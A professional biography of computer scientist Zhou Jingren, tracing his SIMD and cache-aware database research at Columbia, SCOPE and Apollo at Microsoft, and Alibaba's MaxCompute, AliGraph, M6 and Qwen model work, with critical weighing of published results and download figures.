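# Zhou Jingren: a professional biography

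## Database research at Columbia and data systems at Microsoft, to 2015

Zhou Jingren (周靖人), who signs his English papers Jingren Zhou, is a computer scientist and has been chief scientist of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company, since June 2026. From late 2022 until April 2026 he was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, the group's business renting computing power, storage and software over the internet. There he oversaw Qwen (in Chinese Tongyi Qianwen, 通义千问), Alibaba's family of AI models. Many Qwen models are open-weight, which means anyone may download their parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the models on their own machines. Company speakers usually call them "open source", though developers often withhold the training data and code. Zhou trained in databases, and most of what he published before 2015 deals with how to get answers from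 large bodies of data faster.

Zhou states on his web page that he took his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China and his doctorate in computer science at Columbia University in New York. Tech Buzz China's career profile, *ZHOU Jingren (周靖人)* (2026), dates the first degree to 1994–99 and the doctorate to 1999–2004. His papers fit those dates. He was publishing from Columbia by 2002, and *Improving Database Performance on Simultaneous Multithreading Processors* (Zhou, Cieslewicz and colleagues, 2005), which reports further joint work with the university, gives his address as Microsoft Research.

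### The Columbia papers

Zhou wrote his main Columbia papers with one co-author, Kenneth A. Ross, a database researcher at the university. The papers responded to a change in hardware. Disk access had long been the slow part of a database query, but around 2000 memory became cheap enough to hold many databases entirely, and the bottleneck moved to the processor and the transfer of data between it and memory.

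A processor loses time in two main ways when it runs a query. It keeps recently used data in caches, small fast memories on the chip, and stalls when it has to fetch data from main memory. On the Pentium 4 that Zhou and Ross used, a miss in the second-level cache took 276 clock cycles. The processor also begins later instructions before it has finished earlier ones. When a program reaches a branch (an "if"), the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and starts again, which took at least 17 cycles on the same chip. Database queries have many branches that are hard to predict, because rows often meet or fail the query's condition in no particular pattern.

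In *Implementing Database Operations Using SIMD Instructions* (2002), Zhou and Ross aimed to reduce conditional branches in database code. A SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instruction acts on several numbers at once. Chip makers had added such instructions for video and graphics, but database programmers made little or no use of them. A SIMD register on the Pentium 4 holds 128 bits, or four 32-bit values, so a program can process a column of one million values in 250,000 comparisons.

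The less obvious gain is that the program no longer needs an "if" for each row, so the processor never has to predict whether a row will match. Suppose a query asks for the sum of all values above 10, and the register holds 3, 12, 7 and 20. One comparison produces a mask with four slots, filled with ones where the value is above 10 and with zeros where it isn't. A bitwise AND of the mask and the values leaves 0, 12, 0 and 20. One more instruction adds those numbers to four running totals, which the program combines at the end.

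On a table of a million records, a fifth of which met the condition, sums, counts, minimums and maximums all ran more than four times as fast as before. Four-way parallelism alone can speed up a program by at most a factor of four. The rest of the gain came from avoiding branch mispredictions, which had taken 40% of the original program's time. Returning every matching row was only about 2.5 times as fast, because the program still had to write out the matches one by one.

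Joins, which match rows in one table with rows in another, gained the most. The new code was almost four times as fast with a simple equality condition and about nine times as fast with range conditions. For one range query, Zhou and Ross attributed 40 of the roughly 86 seconds saved to avoiding mispredictions and 30 to parallelism. The other 16 were saved because the Pentium 4's SIMD instructions did floating-point arithmetic faster than its ordinary ones, which may not be true of other chips. Zhou and Ross also noted that the method needs fixed-length numbers stored column by column and does little for text. Programmers had to convert the code themselves, because Intel's compiler failed to convert any of the code in the experiments automatically.

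They also worked on indexes, the sorted trees that let a database find a key without reading the whole table. Within one node of the tree the usual method is binary search, which halves the range at each step. Each halving is close to a coin toss for the branch predictor. Comparing the search key with every key in the node, four at a time, avoids that trouble but takes longer as the node grows. Zhou and Ross combined the two: binary search down to a segment of *L* keys, then a SIMD scan of the segment. For a node with *n* keys the cost is roughly

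*a* log₂(*n*/*L*) + *bL* + *c*

where *a* is the cost of one binary step, *b* the cost of scanning one key and *c* a fixed overhead. Setting the derivative with respect to *L* to zero gives *L* = *a*/(*b* ln 2), so the best segment length does not depend on the size of the node. If the two kinds of step cost about the same, there is no point in scanning at all. But SIMD makes *b* smaller and mispredictions make *a* larger, and for their machine the formula gave about 63 keys. Measurement put the best length at around 60.

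In a complete index of ten million keys, all of this sped up searches by only about 10%. The next paper addressed the remaining costs, including cache misses.

An index of that size is far larger than the cache, which held 256 kilobytes on the Pentium 4. Successive lookups usually end at different leaves of the tree, and loading a new leaf pushes an earlier one out of the cache, so the earlier leaf must be loaded again when a later lookup needs it. Ross and J. Rao, as well as other researchers, had already reshaped index trees to suit the cache, but they had looked at one lookup at a time. Zhou and Ross (2003), in *Buffering Accesses to Memory-Resident Index Structures*, showed that even in Rao and Ross's CSB+-tree, cache misses accounted for more than 30% of the running time when many lookups followed one another.

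Their solution was to process lookups in batches. Every node below the root has a buffer that collects lookups arriving from the level above. When the buffer is full, the program loads the node once and sends the whole batch to the next level. Copying lookups into buffers adds work, but the program loads nodes less often. Throughput was about three times that of an ordinary B+-tree, the standard database index, and about twice that of the CSB+-tree and of the R-tree, an index for spatial data.

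Buffering trades response time and memory for higher throughput, which suits bulk work. A single lookup gains nothing from waiting, so the database would still handle it without buffering. In the fixed-size version, the buffers together take up about as much memory as the index. For a continuous stream of lookups, Zhou and Ross could still more than double throughput while answering each one within a second.

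The same idea applies to program code, which has its own cache. A typical database engine passes rows one at a time through a chain of operators, such as a scan followed by a join, and the code for one operator keeps pushing the code for the others out of the instruction cache. In *Buffering Database Operations for Enhanced Instruction Cache Performance*, Zhou and Ross (2004) added a lightweight buffer operator that collects rows, so that each operator can process a batch before the next one runs. In the open-source database PostgreSQL, with the data in memory, buffering cut instruction-cache misses by up to 80%. Queries ran at most 15% faster, which suggests that these misses had accounted for a fairly small part of the running time.

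### Microsoft and SCOPE

Zhou spent about eleven years at Microsoft. GeekWire, citing his LinkedIn profile, reported that he was a database researcher for four years and then a manager responsible for big-data architecture and distributed computing for nearly seven. His title was partner development manager. He became a vice president at Alibaba in June 2015, so he would have moved into management in about 2008. The first paper on SCOPE, the system most closely associated with him, appeared that year.

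SCOPE (Structured Computations Optimized for Parallel Execution) is a language and a system for analysing data sets too large for one machine. Its best-known user was Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In slides for a 2010 talk, Zhou placed it at Bing's back end, where large batch jobs turned crawled web pages and usage records into data sets for the live search service.

The obvious alternative was MapReduce, which Google had made popular. A programmer writes a "map" function that groups the data and a "reduce" function that summarises each group, and the system runs copies of both on many machines. In the 2008 paper *SCOPE*, Chaiken, Jenkins and colleagues objected that this forced people to write custom code even to filter out a few rows. Anyone with a complicated analysis also had to set the order of the steps by hand, and a bad order can make a job slower by orders of magnitude. An ordinary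 database leaves that choice to its query optimiser, the component that finds the most efficient way to carry out a request. SCOPE therefore gave users a language close to SQL, the standard database language. They described the result they wanted as if they were working on a single machine, and could add their own functions, written in the programming language C#, where the built-in commands fell short.

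Their running example is a six-line script that finds every query typed more than 1,000 times in a search log and lists the most frequent first. A compiler checks the script, and the system turns it into a graph of tasks, in which each task is a small program and each link carries data from one task to the next.

The log is stored in pieces of a few hundred megabytes, spread over many machines. Tasks read the pieces in parallel and extract the query strings. The machines in each rack then combine their counts before sending them on, because the network between racks is easy to overload. Suppose "weather" appears 600 times in one rack, 300 in another and 250 in a third. The system sends all the partial counts for a given query string to the same place, where a task adds up the three for "weather" to get 1,150. The filter has to run after this step, because the count from any one rack would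 be too low to keep "weather". Tasks then sort the remaining queries, a single machine merges the sorted lists, and a last task writes the result to a file.

A program called the job manager coordinates this work. It starts each task once the task's inputs are ready and tries to place it on the machine that holds the data, or at least in the same rack. If a task fails, the job manager runs it again, but it ends the job after too many failures.

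The optimiser generates equivalent versions of a plan, estimates how much work each would take and keeps the one that takes the least. Little of this was new, as the design followed Cascades, an existing framework for optimisers. In the lecture slides *Cascades and the Scope system*, Friedman (2026), a Microsoft engineer, traces the code to a 2006 offshoot of the optimiser in SQL Server, the company's commercial database. Unlike a database on one machine, the Scope optimiser must also consider where the rows are. Splitting a large data set afresh means sending much of it across the network, so the optimiser looks for splits that it can skip. If the system has already divided a table by customer, all the rows for one customer on one date are already together, and a count by customer and date needs no new split. Zhou, Bruno and Lin returned to this subject in 2012 in *Advanced Partitioning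 Techniques for Massively Distributed Computation*.

Chaiken and colleagues published a small test of SCOPE, running a standard set of business queries on 84 machines and databases of up to one terabyte. For the two queries they reported, performance scaled linearly with the number of machines and the amount of data. They gave ratios instead of running times and timed no rival system, so the test is evidence that SCOPE scaled but gives little indication of how fast it was. They compared SCOPE with MapReduce on programming effort. A word-counting program that needed about 70 lines of C++ in MapReduce took five or six lines in SCOPE.

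SCOPE's record in use is better evidence. The 2008 paper describes clusters of hundreds or thousands of machines. In *SCOPE*, an invited talk, Zhou (2013) described daily use on tens of thousands. SCOPE was still running in February 2026 as one of about ten database engines inside Microsoft, and Friedman mentions that customers had begun to hit the five-petabyte (five million gigabytes) limit on input to a single job. Microsoft has never offered SCOPE to the public or released its code, so nearly everything known about its performance comes from the people who built or ran it.

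On the evidence of the 2008 paper and a 2010 patent application, Zhou was one of several people who designed SCOPE. The paper lists seven authors alphabetically, Ronnie Chaiken, Bob Jenkins, Per-Åke Larson, Bill Ramsey, Darren Shakib, Simon Weaver and Zhou, so his last place doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The patent application, *SCOPE* (Chaiken, Dedu-Constantin and colleagues, 2010), names eight inventors, also in alphabetical order. The paper's acknowledgements thank Robert Ragno and Mike Schultz for their work on an earlier prototype, and a separate team for Cosmos, the storage and computing platform on which SCOPE ran.

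Zhou has a stronger claim to credit for the optimiser. He lists himself as first author, ahead of Larson and Chaiken, of a 2010 paper on bringing partitioning and parallel plans into it, and he is also the first of six authors on the long 2012 journal article about SCOPE. Neither list is alphabetical, and in computer science the first author in such a list has usually done most of the work. Nicolas Bruno co-wrote several of the optimiser papers, and Friedman credits him with the step that rejoins the shared parts of a plan after optimisation. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, named Zhou a 2024 fellow for contributions to cloud computing and query processing, according to *Jingren Zhou Recognized as ACM Fellow for Pioneering Contributions to Cloud Computing*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila.

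### Apollo

On a busy cluster, thousands of tasks compete for machines. Apollo was the scheduler that decided which machine ran each task. Zhou and seven co-authors presented it in 2014 at OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems. Because a single central scheduler becomes a bottleneck as a cluster grows, Apollo divided the decisions among many schedulers working at once and coordinated them so that they did not all send tasks to the same idle machines.

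It managed Microsoft's SCOPE clusters, which for years ran only SCOPE. By 2019 the system handled clusters of more than 50,000 machines and made many thousands of scheduling decisions per second, while keeping a high share of the hardware in use. Some of that growth may have come after Zhou left. By 2019 Microsoft also wanted other kinds of software to share the same machines, and Friedman's slides show a different resource manager alongside SCOPE.

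Zhou's personal contribution to Apollo is less clear than his contribution to the optimiser. The paper lists Eric Boutin, Jaliya Ekanayake, Wei Lin, Bing Shi, Zhou Jingren, Zhengping Qian, Ming Wu and Lidong Zhou, in that order. The first five names are in alphabetical order, as are the last three, which suggests two teams listed one after the other but doesn't show who did what. Zhou Jingren had been a manager for about six years when the paper came out. He may have designed some of the scheduler or mainly run the group that built it.

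## Data platforms, search and early large models at Alibaba, 2015–2022

Zhou almost certainly joined Alibaba in 2015, although some accounts date his arrival a year later. The LinkedIn profile cited by GeekWire lists him as a vice president from June 2015. Alizila also gives 2015, as does China Economic Review's *Alibaba names AI-lab leader as new group partner*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. A short biography from Fudan University gives July 2016, but that is when the news came out, probably a year after he started. Early that month, Li (2016) reported in *前微软合伙人周靖人加入阿里云 任首席科学家* ("Former Microsoft partner Zhou Jingren joins Alibaba Cloud as chief scientist") that he had confirmed the move.

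As chief scientist of Alibaba Cloud, Zhou ran the big-data platform and headed iDST, the Institute of Data Science and Technologies, which Alibaba had set up in 2014 to research speech, language, images, video and large-scale machine learning. His engineers worked in China and the United States.

In October 2017 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, launched a more ambitious research institute, DAMO Academy, and promised it more than 100 billion yuan over three years. According to TMTPost's *阿里还需要周靖人吗？* ("Does Alibaba still need Zhou Jingren?"), DAMO gathered 13 leading scientists in its first two years to lead research in fields from robotics to quantum computing. Zhou was one of them, and he was the academy's deputy head in early 2026.

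He held operating jobs at the same time. By October 2017 he ran Alibaba's search division and its computing platform, and he later became president of the New Retail Intelligent Engine business unit, which built search and recommendation for the group's online shops. His own web page also lists the advertising platform among his responsibilities. He also worked on projects at Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Zhou has said that moving between roles helped his technical judgement because he saw so many different uses of the technology.

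### MaxCompute

The big-data platform was the job closest to his work at Microsoft. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Progress and Prospects of Alibaba's Big Data Technology*, Alibaba started its data warehouse in 2002 on Oracle software. In 2008 it adopted Hadoop, the open-source counterpart of Google's MapReduce, and in 2009 it launched its own system, Apsara. The Hadoop system grew to 5,000 machines. In 2014 and 2015 Alibaba was running both systems, and it decided to merge them in a project called Moon Landing. Alibaba Cloud chose the in-house system because it needed a platform that could work across several clusters, had good security and was stable enough for financial records. That system is now called MaxCompute.

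Others had therefore settled much of the basic design before Zhou arrived or soon afterwards. Alizila credits him with leading development of a "next-generation computing platform", which probably refers to the later versions.

MaxCompute, like SCOPE, turns SQL-style requests into optimised plans and spreads the work over a cluster. By 2017 a MaxCompute cluster could contain more than 10,000 servers. The biggest difference is that Alibaba, unlike Microsoft, sold its system to other companies, which could pay in advance or according to the amount of data. MaxCompute also had to settle accounts between merchants, suppliers and banks, where a small error does more harm than in the search data SCOPE handled for Bing. Alibaba Cloud said the platform handled 99% of Alibaba's data storage and 95% of its computing.

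In October 2017 Zhou and an Intel vice president presented a benchmark result for MaxCompute and PAI, Alibaba's machine-learning platform. The test was adapted from TPCx-BB, a standard big-data benchmark that mixes SQL queries with machine learning and other work. Alibaba Cloud reported a score of about 7,000 on 100 terabytes of data and called it a world first at that size. The best official result at the time was 1,491, and no official test had gone beyond 10 terabytes. Alibaba's result shows that the platform could run a varied workload on 100 terabytes, but its score isn't directly comparable with the official ones because the company had modified the benchmark.

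Zhou's professional honours mainly recognise his work on cloud computing and data systems. The IEEE, a professional society for engineers, made him a fellow in 2018 for contributions to cloud computing and big data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him one of its 55 new fellows for 2024, citing his cloud and database work but not large AI models.

### Finding and ranking products

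Taobao, Alibaba's main consumer marketplace, has too many products and visitors to score every product for every visitor. One sample of its data, which Zhou's colleagues used in a 2019 paper, has 483 million users and 9.7 million items. Scoring every pair would take about 4.7 quadrillion calculations, and the scores would soon be out of date.

Large recommendation systems therefore usually work in two stages. The first quickly narrows millions of products to perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A common method gives each shopper and product an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the system has learned about them. For example, a shopper might have the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a tent (0.8, 0.2) and a lipstick (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the shopper's numbers by the matching numbers for each product and adding the results gives 0.74 for the tent and 0.18 for the lipstick,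 so the tent goes on to the second stage. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the search is fast because the system can compute and index the product embeddings in advance.

The second stage runs a slower, more accurate model on only the candidates. It uses details such as the price and what the shopper has just clicked on to estimate the chance of a click or a purchase, then sorts the products by that estimate. Search works similarly, but the candidates also have to match the query.

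AliGraph was a system for producing embeddings of this kind. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) presented it in *AliGraph* at VLDB, a leading database conference. Zhou Jingren was the last of the paper's eight authors. The system treated the shop as a graph whose vertices were users and items. A link recorded that a user had clicked on an item, saved it, put it in a basket or bought it. Recommending a product then amounted to predicting a link that wasn't there yet.

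AliGraph supports graph neural networks. Each vertex starts with a list of numbers describing its attributes. In every round, the program samples some of the vertex's neighbours, merges their lists into one and combines the result with the vertex's own list. After one round, a shopper's updated list, called an embedding, reflects the products she has clicked on, and after two it also reflects the other people who clicked on them.

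This is easy to do on a small graph, but Alibaba's could have tens of billions of vertices and take up more than 10 terabytes. The graph has to be split over many machines, and fetching a neighbour from another machine is slow. Much of AliGraph's design deals with that cost. It has three layers:

- The storage layer divides the graph so that few links cross between machines. It keeps attributes in a separate table, because a vertex's identifier needs at most 8 bytes while its attributes can take up to a kilobyte, and many vertices share the same ones.
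- The sampling layer picks the vertices to train on and their neighbours, along with "negative" examples, pairs with no link between them.
- The operator layer does the merging and combining. It saves intermediate results so that vertices in the same batch can share them.

The storage layer also copies the neighbours of some vertices onto several machines. To choose which, Zhu and colleagues gave each vertex an importance score:

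importance = (number of vertices that lead to it) / (number of vertices it leads to)

The numerator measures how often other vertices will need the copy, and the denominator measures how much space it will take. The researchers proved that if the numbers of links follow a power law, as they often do in real networks, the importance scores do too, so only a few vertices score highly. In practice, copying the neighbours of about 20% of vertices was enough, and choosing those vertices by score took 40–50% less time than choosing them at random.

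AliGraph built the graph for the Taobao sample, which had 6.8 billion links, in five minutes. Zhu and colleagues compared this with the several hours that PowerGraph, an earlier system, usually took, but they did not report running PowerGraph on the same data. Sharing intermediate results made AliGraph's operators about 13 times as fast.

The accuracy results were more mixed. On a smaller Taobao sample, one of the team's new models scored 89.9 on F1, a measure that balances missed links against false ones, compared with 84.9 for the best rival. Another model ran two to three times as fast as the method it was based on, but its F1 score fell from 57.9 to 51.0, a larger loss than the paper's word "comparable" suggests. Alibaba used AliGraph for product recommendation and personalised search, but these tests measured predictions on stored data, not the system's effect on sales.

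### The M6 models

Zhou's responsibility for search also influenced his first large AI models. In an April 2025 interview with LatePost, a Chinese business outlet, he said that understanding a product meant combining its pictures with its description, reviews and click records. In *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, Pandaily's English version of the interview, he dates this work to 2019. Alizila says he began working on large models in 2020. The first M6 paper came out in March 2021.

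*M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) described a model that handled both text and images, trained on 292 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 1.9 terabytes of images. It could write product descriptions, answer questions about images and, after further training, draw products that did not exist, such as high heels in military camouflage. The team, which included researchers from Tsinghua University, called both the data set and the model the largest of their kind in Chinese.

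They built two large versions. One had 10 billion parameters and was "dense", which means that every parameter takes part in processing every input. The other had 100 billion and used a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, each layer contains a block of calculations that every token (a word or a piece of one) passes through. In the larger M6 each layer had 1,024 such blocks, the "experts", and a small gating network that sent each token to only a few of them. The output of the layer is

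*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* is the token's list of numbers, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the result from expert *i*, *p*ᵢ is the weight that the gating network gives that expert, and the sum runs over the chosen experts only. If the gate gives three experts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and keeps the top two, the output is 0.6 times the first result plus 0.3 times the second. The third expert does no work. A model can therefore have many more parameters with little extra computing per token.

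The experts are on different processors, so every such layer has to send tokens between machines and back. As with SCOPE, moving data is a large part of the work. Popular experts can also become overloaded, so each has a limit on the number of tokens it accepts. With 8,192 tokens, 1,024 experts and a 25% margin, each expert accepts at most ten tokens, and any extra tokens skip that step.

The 100-billion-parameter model came close to the dense one in about half the training time. Its error (log perplexity, where lower is better) was 2.297, against 2.253. Lin and colleagues warned in a footnote that the comparison was not yet fair, because the dense model had already had a round of training on text. They tested only the dense model and a smaller one on practical tasks, such as captioning and answering questions, so those results give no evidence that the extra 90 billion parameters made the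 model more useful.

Two larger versions followed within months. In *M6-T*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) reached one trillion parameters on 480 Nvidia processors. They had found that sending each token to two experts gave better results than sending it to one, but that picking them one at a time, best first, slowed training. So they split the experts into groups and picked the best from each group at the same time. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, this cut perplexity on image captions from 6.97 to 5.64. At a trillion parameters, the new design learned about five times as fast as an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size. But the run lasted only 30,000 steps because the team was short of computing power and the machines were unstable.

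In October 2021, *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described a model with ten trillion parameters, trained on 512 processors in about ten days. The researchers began with a model whose 48 layers shared one set of parameters, which needs far less memory. Once it had learned the basics, they copied that set into every layer and let the copies change independently as training continued. A training step took 14 seconds in the first stage and about 180 in the second, when the processors had to keep fetching parameters from ordinary computer memory.

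These savings were real, but they only reduced the resources needed to train a model of a given size. Lin and colleagues left open whether the size helped on practical tasks, and their own small-scale test gives some reason to doubt that it did. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained for longer by the new method, scored 16.52 on a standard language test, while an ordinary model with 350 million scored 16.59. Parameter counts were a popular measure of progress in 2021 but are much less so now. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model of April 2025, also a mixture of experts, had 235 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of M6-10T's total.

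Zhou is listed near the end of the author list on all three papers. On the first he is 23rd of 25, after three joint first authors and ahead of the two corresponding authors. That position fits a senior manager who backed the project, and Alizila's claim that he "spearheaded" Alibaba's large models makes most sense if that was his role. Two of his co-authors, Lin Junyang and Zhou Chang, later led the Qwen model team in turn. Both had joined Alibaba straight from university, and former employees told TMTPost that Zhou Jingren was willing to give young people responsibility.

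### ModelScope and model-as-a-service

In early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alibaba opened ModelScope, a website where developers can share and download AI models. It started with nearly 400 models, which DAMO Academy had built over its five years. Zhou said in the LatePost interview that few people noticed at first. By the time of his ACM fellowship, Alizila reported that the site had more than 40,000 models and 10 million developers, and called it China's largest open-source AI community.

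The site was part of a wider idea that Zhou called model-as-a-service. Cloud companies first rented out computing power, storage and networks, then added platforms such as MaxCompute for handling data and building machine-learning systems. Zhou argued that trained models should be the next layer. A customer who rents a trained model doesn't have to collect the data or pay for the training. The idea also appeals commercially to cloud companies, because every use of a rented model uses their machines.

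Zhou told LatePost that in the autumn of 2022 Alibaba Cloud became the first in the industry to propose model-as-a-service, and Alizila calls him a pioneer of the concept. The claim to have been first comes only from Zhou and his employer. Alibaba Cloud may have been the first to use the phrase, but OpenAI had already been selling access to its GPT-3 model over the internet since 2020.

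## Technology chief of Alibaba Cloud and head of Qwen, late 2022 to early 2026

In late 2022 Zhou became chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, head of the new Tongyi Lab and deputy head of DAMO Academy, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026). Alibaba formed the lab by moving DAMO's language and vision teams into the cloud business, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). This put the group's large-model researchers in the division that would sell access to their models.

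### What he was in charge of

In the April 2025 interview that Pandaily translated, LatePost called Zhou Jingren the number one person in Alibaba's large-model research. Two of his younger co-authors on M6, Zhou Chang and Lin Junyang, led the work under him. Zhou Chang was technical lead for large models until he left for rival ByteDance in 2024, and Lin led the Qwen team until March 2026. According to Caixin's timeline, Lin headed the Qwen project from the start of the lab, so he and Zhou Chang probably divided the work at first.

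Zhou described a fairly conventional process for choosing the lab's projects. Researchers started with a hypothesis, tested it on a small scale and received more computing power if the results were good. When LatePost asked how someone with an idea that needed 100 processors would get them, Zhou said the lab had platforms for quick, cheap trials, and that nobody could expect to start with a very large model. He also wanted work on reasoning, images, sound, tool use and continuous learning to go on at the same time, because waiting until one of them took off would be too late.

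Zhou's job also included hiring and pay. According to LatePost, Tongyi moved every researcher up one job grade and raised salaries in 2024, while competitors were recruiting its staff. Zhou told LatePost that matching salaries was necessary but wasn't the only way to motivate people.

His authority had limits. In the second half of 2024, Alibaba moved its consumer AI products out of the cloud business to a group under another executive, Wu Jia, and left Tongyi with the research. Zhou also could not make the rest of Alibaba use Qwen. Each of the company's six business units chose its own technology, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Some teams thought so little of Qwen that they kept using other models, such as Meta's Llama, well into 2024.

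### From the first Qwen to Qwen3

Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023 without releasing the weights. The first open model, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-7B, followed in August. Alizila's *Alibaba’s Open-Source AI Journey* (2025) says that researchers and companies could freely use its code, weights and documentation. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, said the team hoped open access would let others build on the work. A 72-billion-parameter version came out that December.

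The Qwen2.5 release in September 2024 was much broader, with 100 open models, including specialised ones for mathematics and code. The main language models came in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba claimed an overall improvement of more than 18% on the previous generation (TechNode, 2024). In *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) judged Qwen2.5 a turning point with developers. From then on, developers based a growing share of new derivative models on Qwen instead of Llama or models from the French company Mistral.

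Qwen3 followed in April 2025 as eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Its main new feature was a switch between quick answers and long reasoning. Until then, developers had used one Qwen model for ordinary conversation and another, QwQ, for problems that needed step-by-step reasoning. *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) noted that Anthropic and Google had recently introduced models that combined the two. Pandaily called Qwen3 the first open model to do so.

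The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the switch works. The team first taught the model to reason, using worked solutions and then reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The reinforcement learning used only 3,995 problems, all with checkable answers. In 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

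The team then trained the model on a mix of two kinds of examples. In the first, a long block of reasoning comes before the answer. In the second, the user's request includes a flag that turns reasoning off, and the reasoning block is left empty. The model learned to follow the latest flag in a conversation and to reason at length if there is none. A developer can also insert the empty block in advance so that the model answers directly.

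Users can also set a "thinking budget". If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, for example 2,000 tokens, the software stops it and inserts a sentence telling it to answer from what it has worked out so far. The team had not trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning. It picked up that ability from learning to answer both with full reasoning and with none.

A switch for reasoning is useful because reasoning improved the largest model's scores on some tests but not others, and its extra tokens would have been wasted on a lot of everyday work. With reasoning on, the model scored 71.1 on a set of difficult science questions and 77.1 on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, against 62.9 and 62.5 with reasoning off. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 83.4 and 83.2, and on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests, reasoning made the result slightly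 worse.

In reasoning mode, the model beat DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese rival almost three times its size, on 17 of the 23 tests the team reported. It lost to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 of them.

Zhou told LatePost that models of this kind would be an important trend. He said they were much harder to train than pure reasoning models because one model had to learn two different patterns of output. Alibaba soon went back to offering separate models for each pattern as well. In July 2025 it showed new open models, including a foundation model and a reasoning model, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

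### Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5

In September 2025 Zhou presented seven major releases at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) reported that he rushed through his slides and still ran over time. Qwen3-Max, the most powerful of the new models, had more than a trillion parameters, over four times as many as the largest model in the April release. An early version ranked third on a leaderboard where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Alibaba did not release the model's weights, just as it had not for earlier Qwen-Max models.

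Qwen3-Max also got a perfect score in mathematical reasoning. Li Wenyao (2025), in *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙”* ("Alibaba Cloud's AI models 'race ahead'"), reports that Zhou attributed this to using tools and running several lines of reasoning in parallel. The score therefore measures a whole system and is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, was open again. The largest open version had 397 billion parameters and used 17 billion of them for each token. The team designed the series to handle images as well as text and to carry out tasks as an agent using software tools. By then Alibaba had a fairly clear pattern of releasing large, capable models openly as well as small ones, while keeping the Max line for paying customers.

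### How many people use Qwen

Alibaba has published download figures since 2024, and they have risen very quickly. Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud’s Model Studio Tops 200,000 Registrations* (2024) reported that Alibaba announced the first 20 million downloads during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The latest figures come from Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, a transcript of a January 2026 state television programme on which Zhou appeared, and from Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026).

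| Date | Downloads | Derivative models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over 20 million | not given | Alizila |
| October 2024 | not given | over 80,000 | Pandaily |
| February 2025 | not given | over 90,000 | Alizila |
| April 2025 | 300 million | over 100,000 | Pandaily |
| September 2025 | over 600 million | 170,000 | KrASIA |
| January 2026 | over 700 million | about 180,000 | Geopolitechs |
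| February 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | Alibaba Group |

Lambert and Brand's independent counts were lower, at 325.4 million downloads in September 2025, when Qwen overtook Llama, and 942.1 million by March 2026. Much of the difference arises because they counted only language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Alibaba's totals also include ModelScope, and at least the September figure seems to cover its image, video and speech models.

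The gap was wider in early 2025. Lambert and Brand give 97 million downloads for March 2025 for all the Chinese models they tracked, a third of what Alibaba reported for Qwen alone a month later. They removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months, which may partly explain why the two counts have since moved closer together.

The company's series of download figures jumps from 700 million, which the programme's host gave on 25 January, to the billion Alibaba published on 6 February. That can't all be real growth, because Lambert and Brand measured only 153.6 million Qwen downloads in the whole of February. The host's number was probably out of date.

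Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, because automated tests fetch small models repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Qwen does best among small models. In the largest size class, above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads, and it also led on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Even so, Qwen's lead among developers is hard to dispute. In February 2026, 69% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024.

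Lambert and Brand score a model by dividing its downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. After two weeks, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had 751,000 downloads, against 84,000 for the tenth-placed model, which gives a score of about 8.9. The 35-billion-parameter version scored 12.1. Those are strong launches, though OpenAI's larger open model had scored about 19 after its first week.

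### Who decided to release the models

The best evidence suggests that Zhou set Alibaba's strategy of open-sourcing its large models. LatePost called him the main decision-maker, and insiders told Caixin that he had defined the strategy, although outsiders often associated it with Lin. The Caixin account comes from an AI-generated summary of its article, which says a little more loosely that the strategy was Zhou's "rather than Lin alone". Zhou could decide what to release, but according to The Information, other parts of Alibaba decided whether to use it.

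The technical reports don't help to separate the roles. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), for example, lists its authors alphabetically by first name.

Zhou described the decision as a natural step. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he said that Alibaba had announced two years earlier that its core Tongyi models would be open. When LatePost, which dates the decision on Qwen to August 2023, asked what worries senior managers had raised, he replied that there had been no heated arguments. Zhou has an interest in making the strategy look consistent, and nobody else has described those discussions publicly.

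### His case for open models

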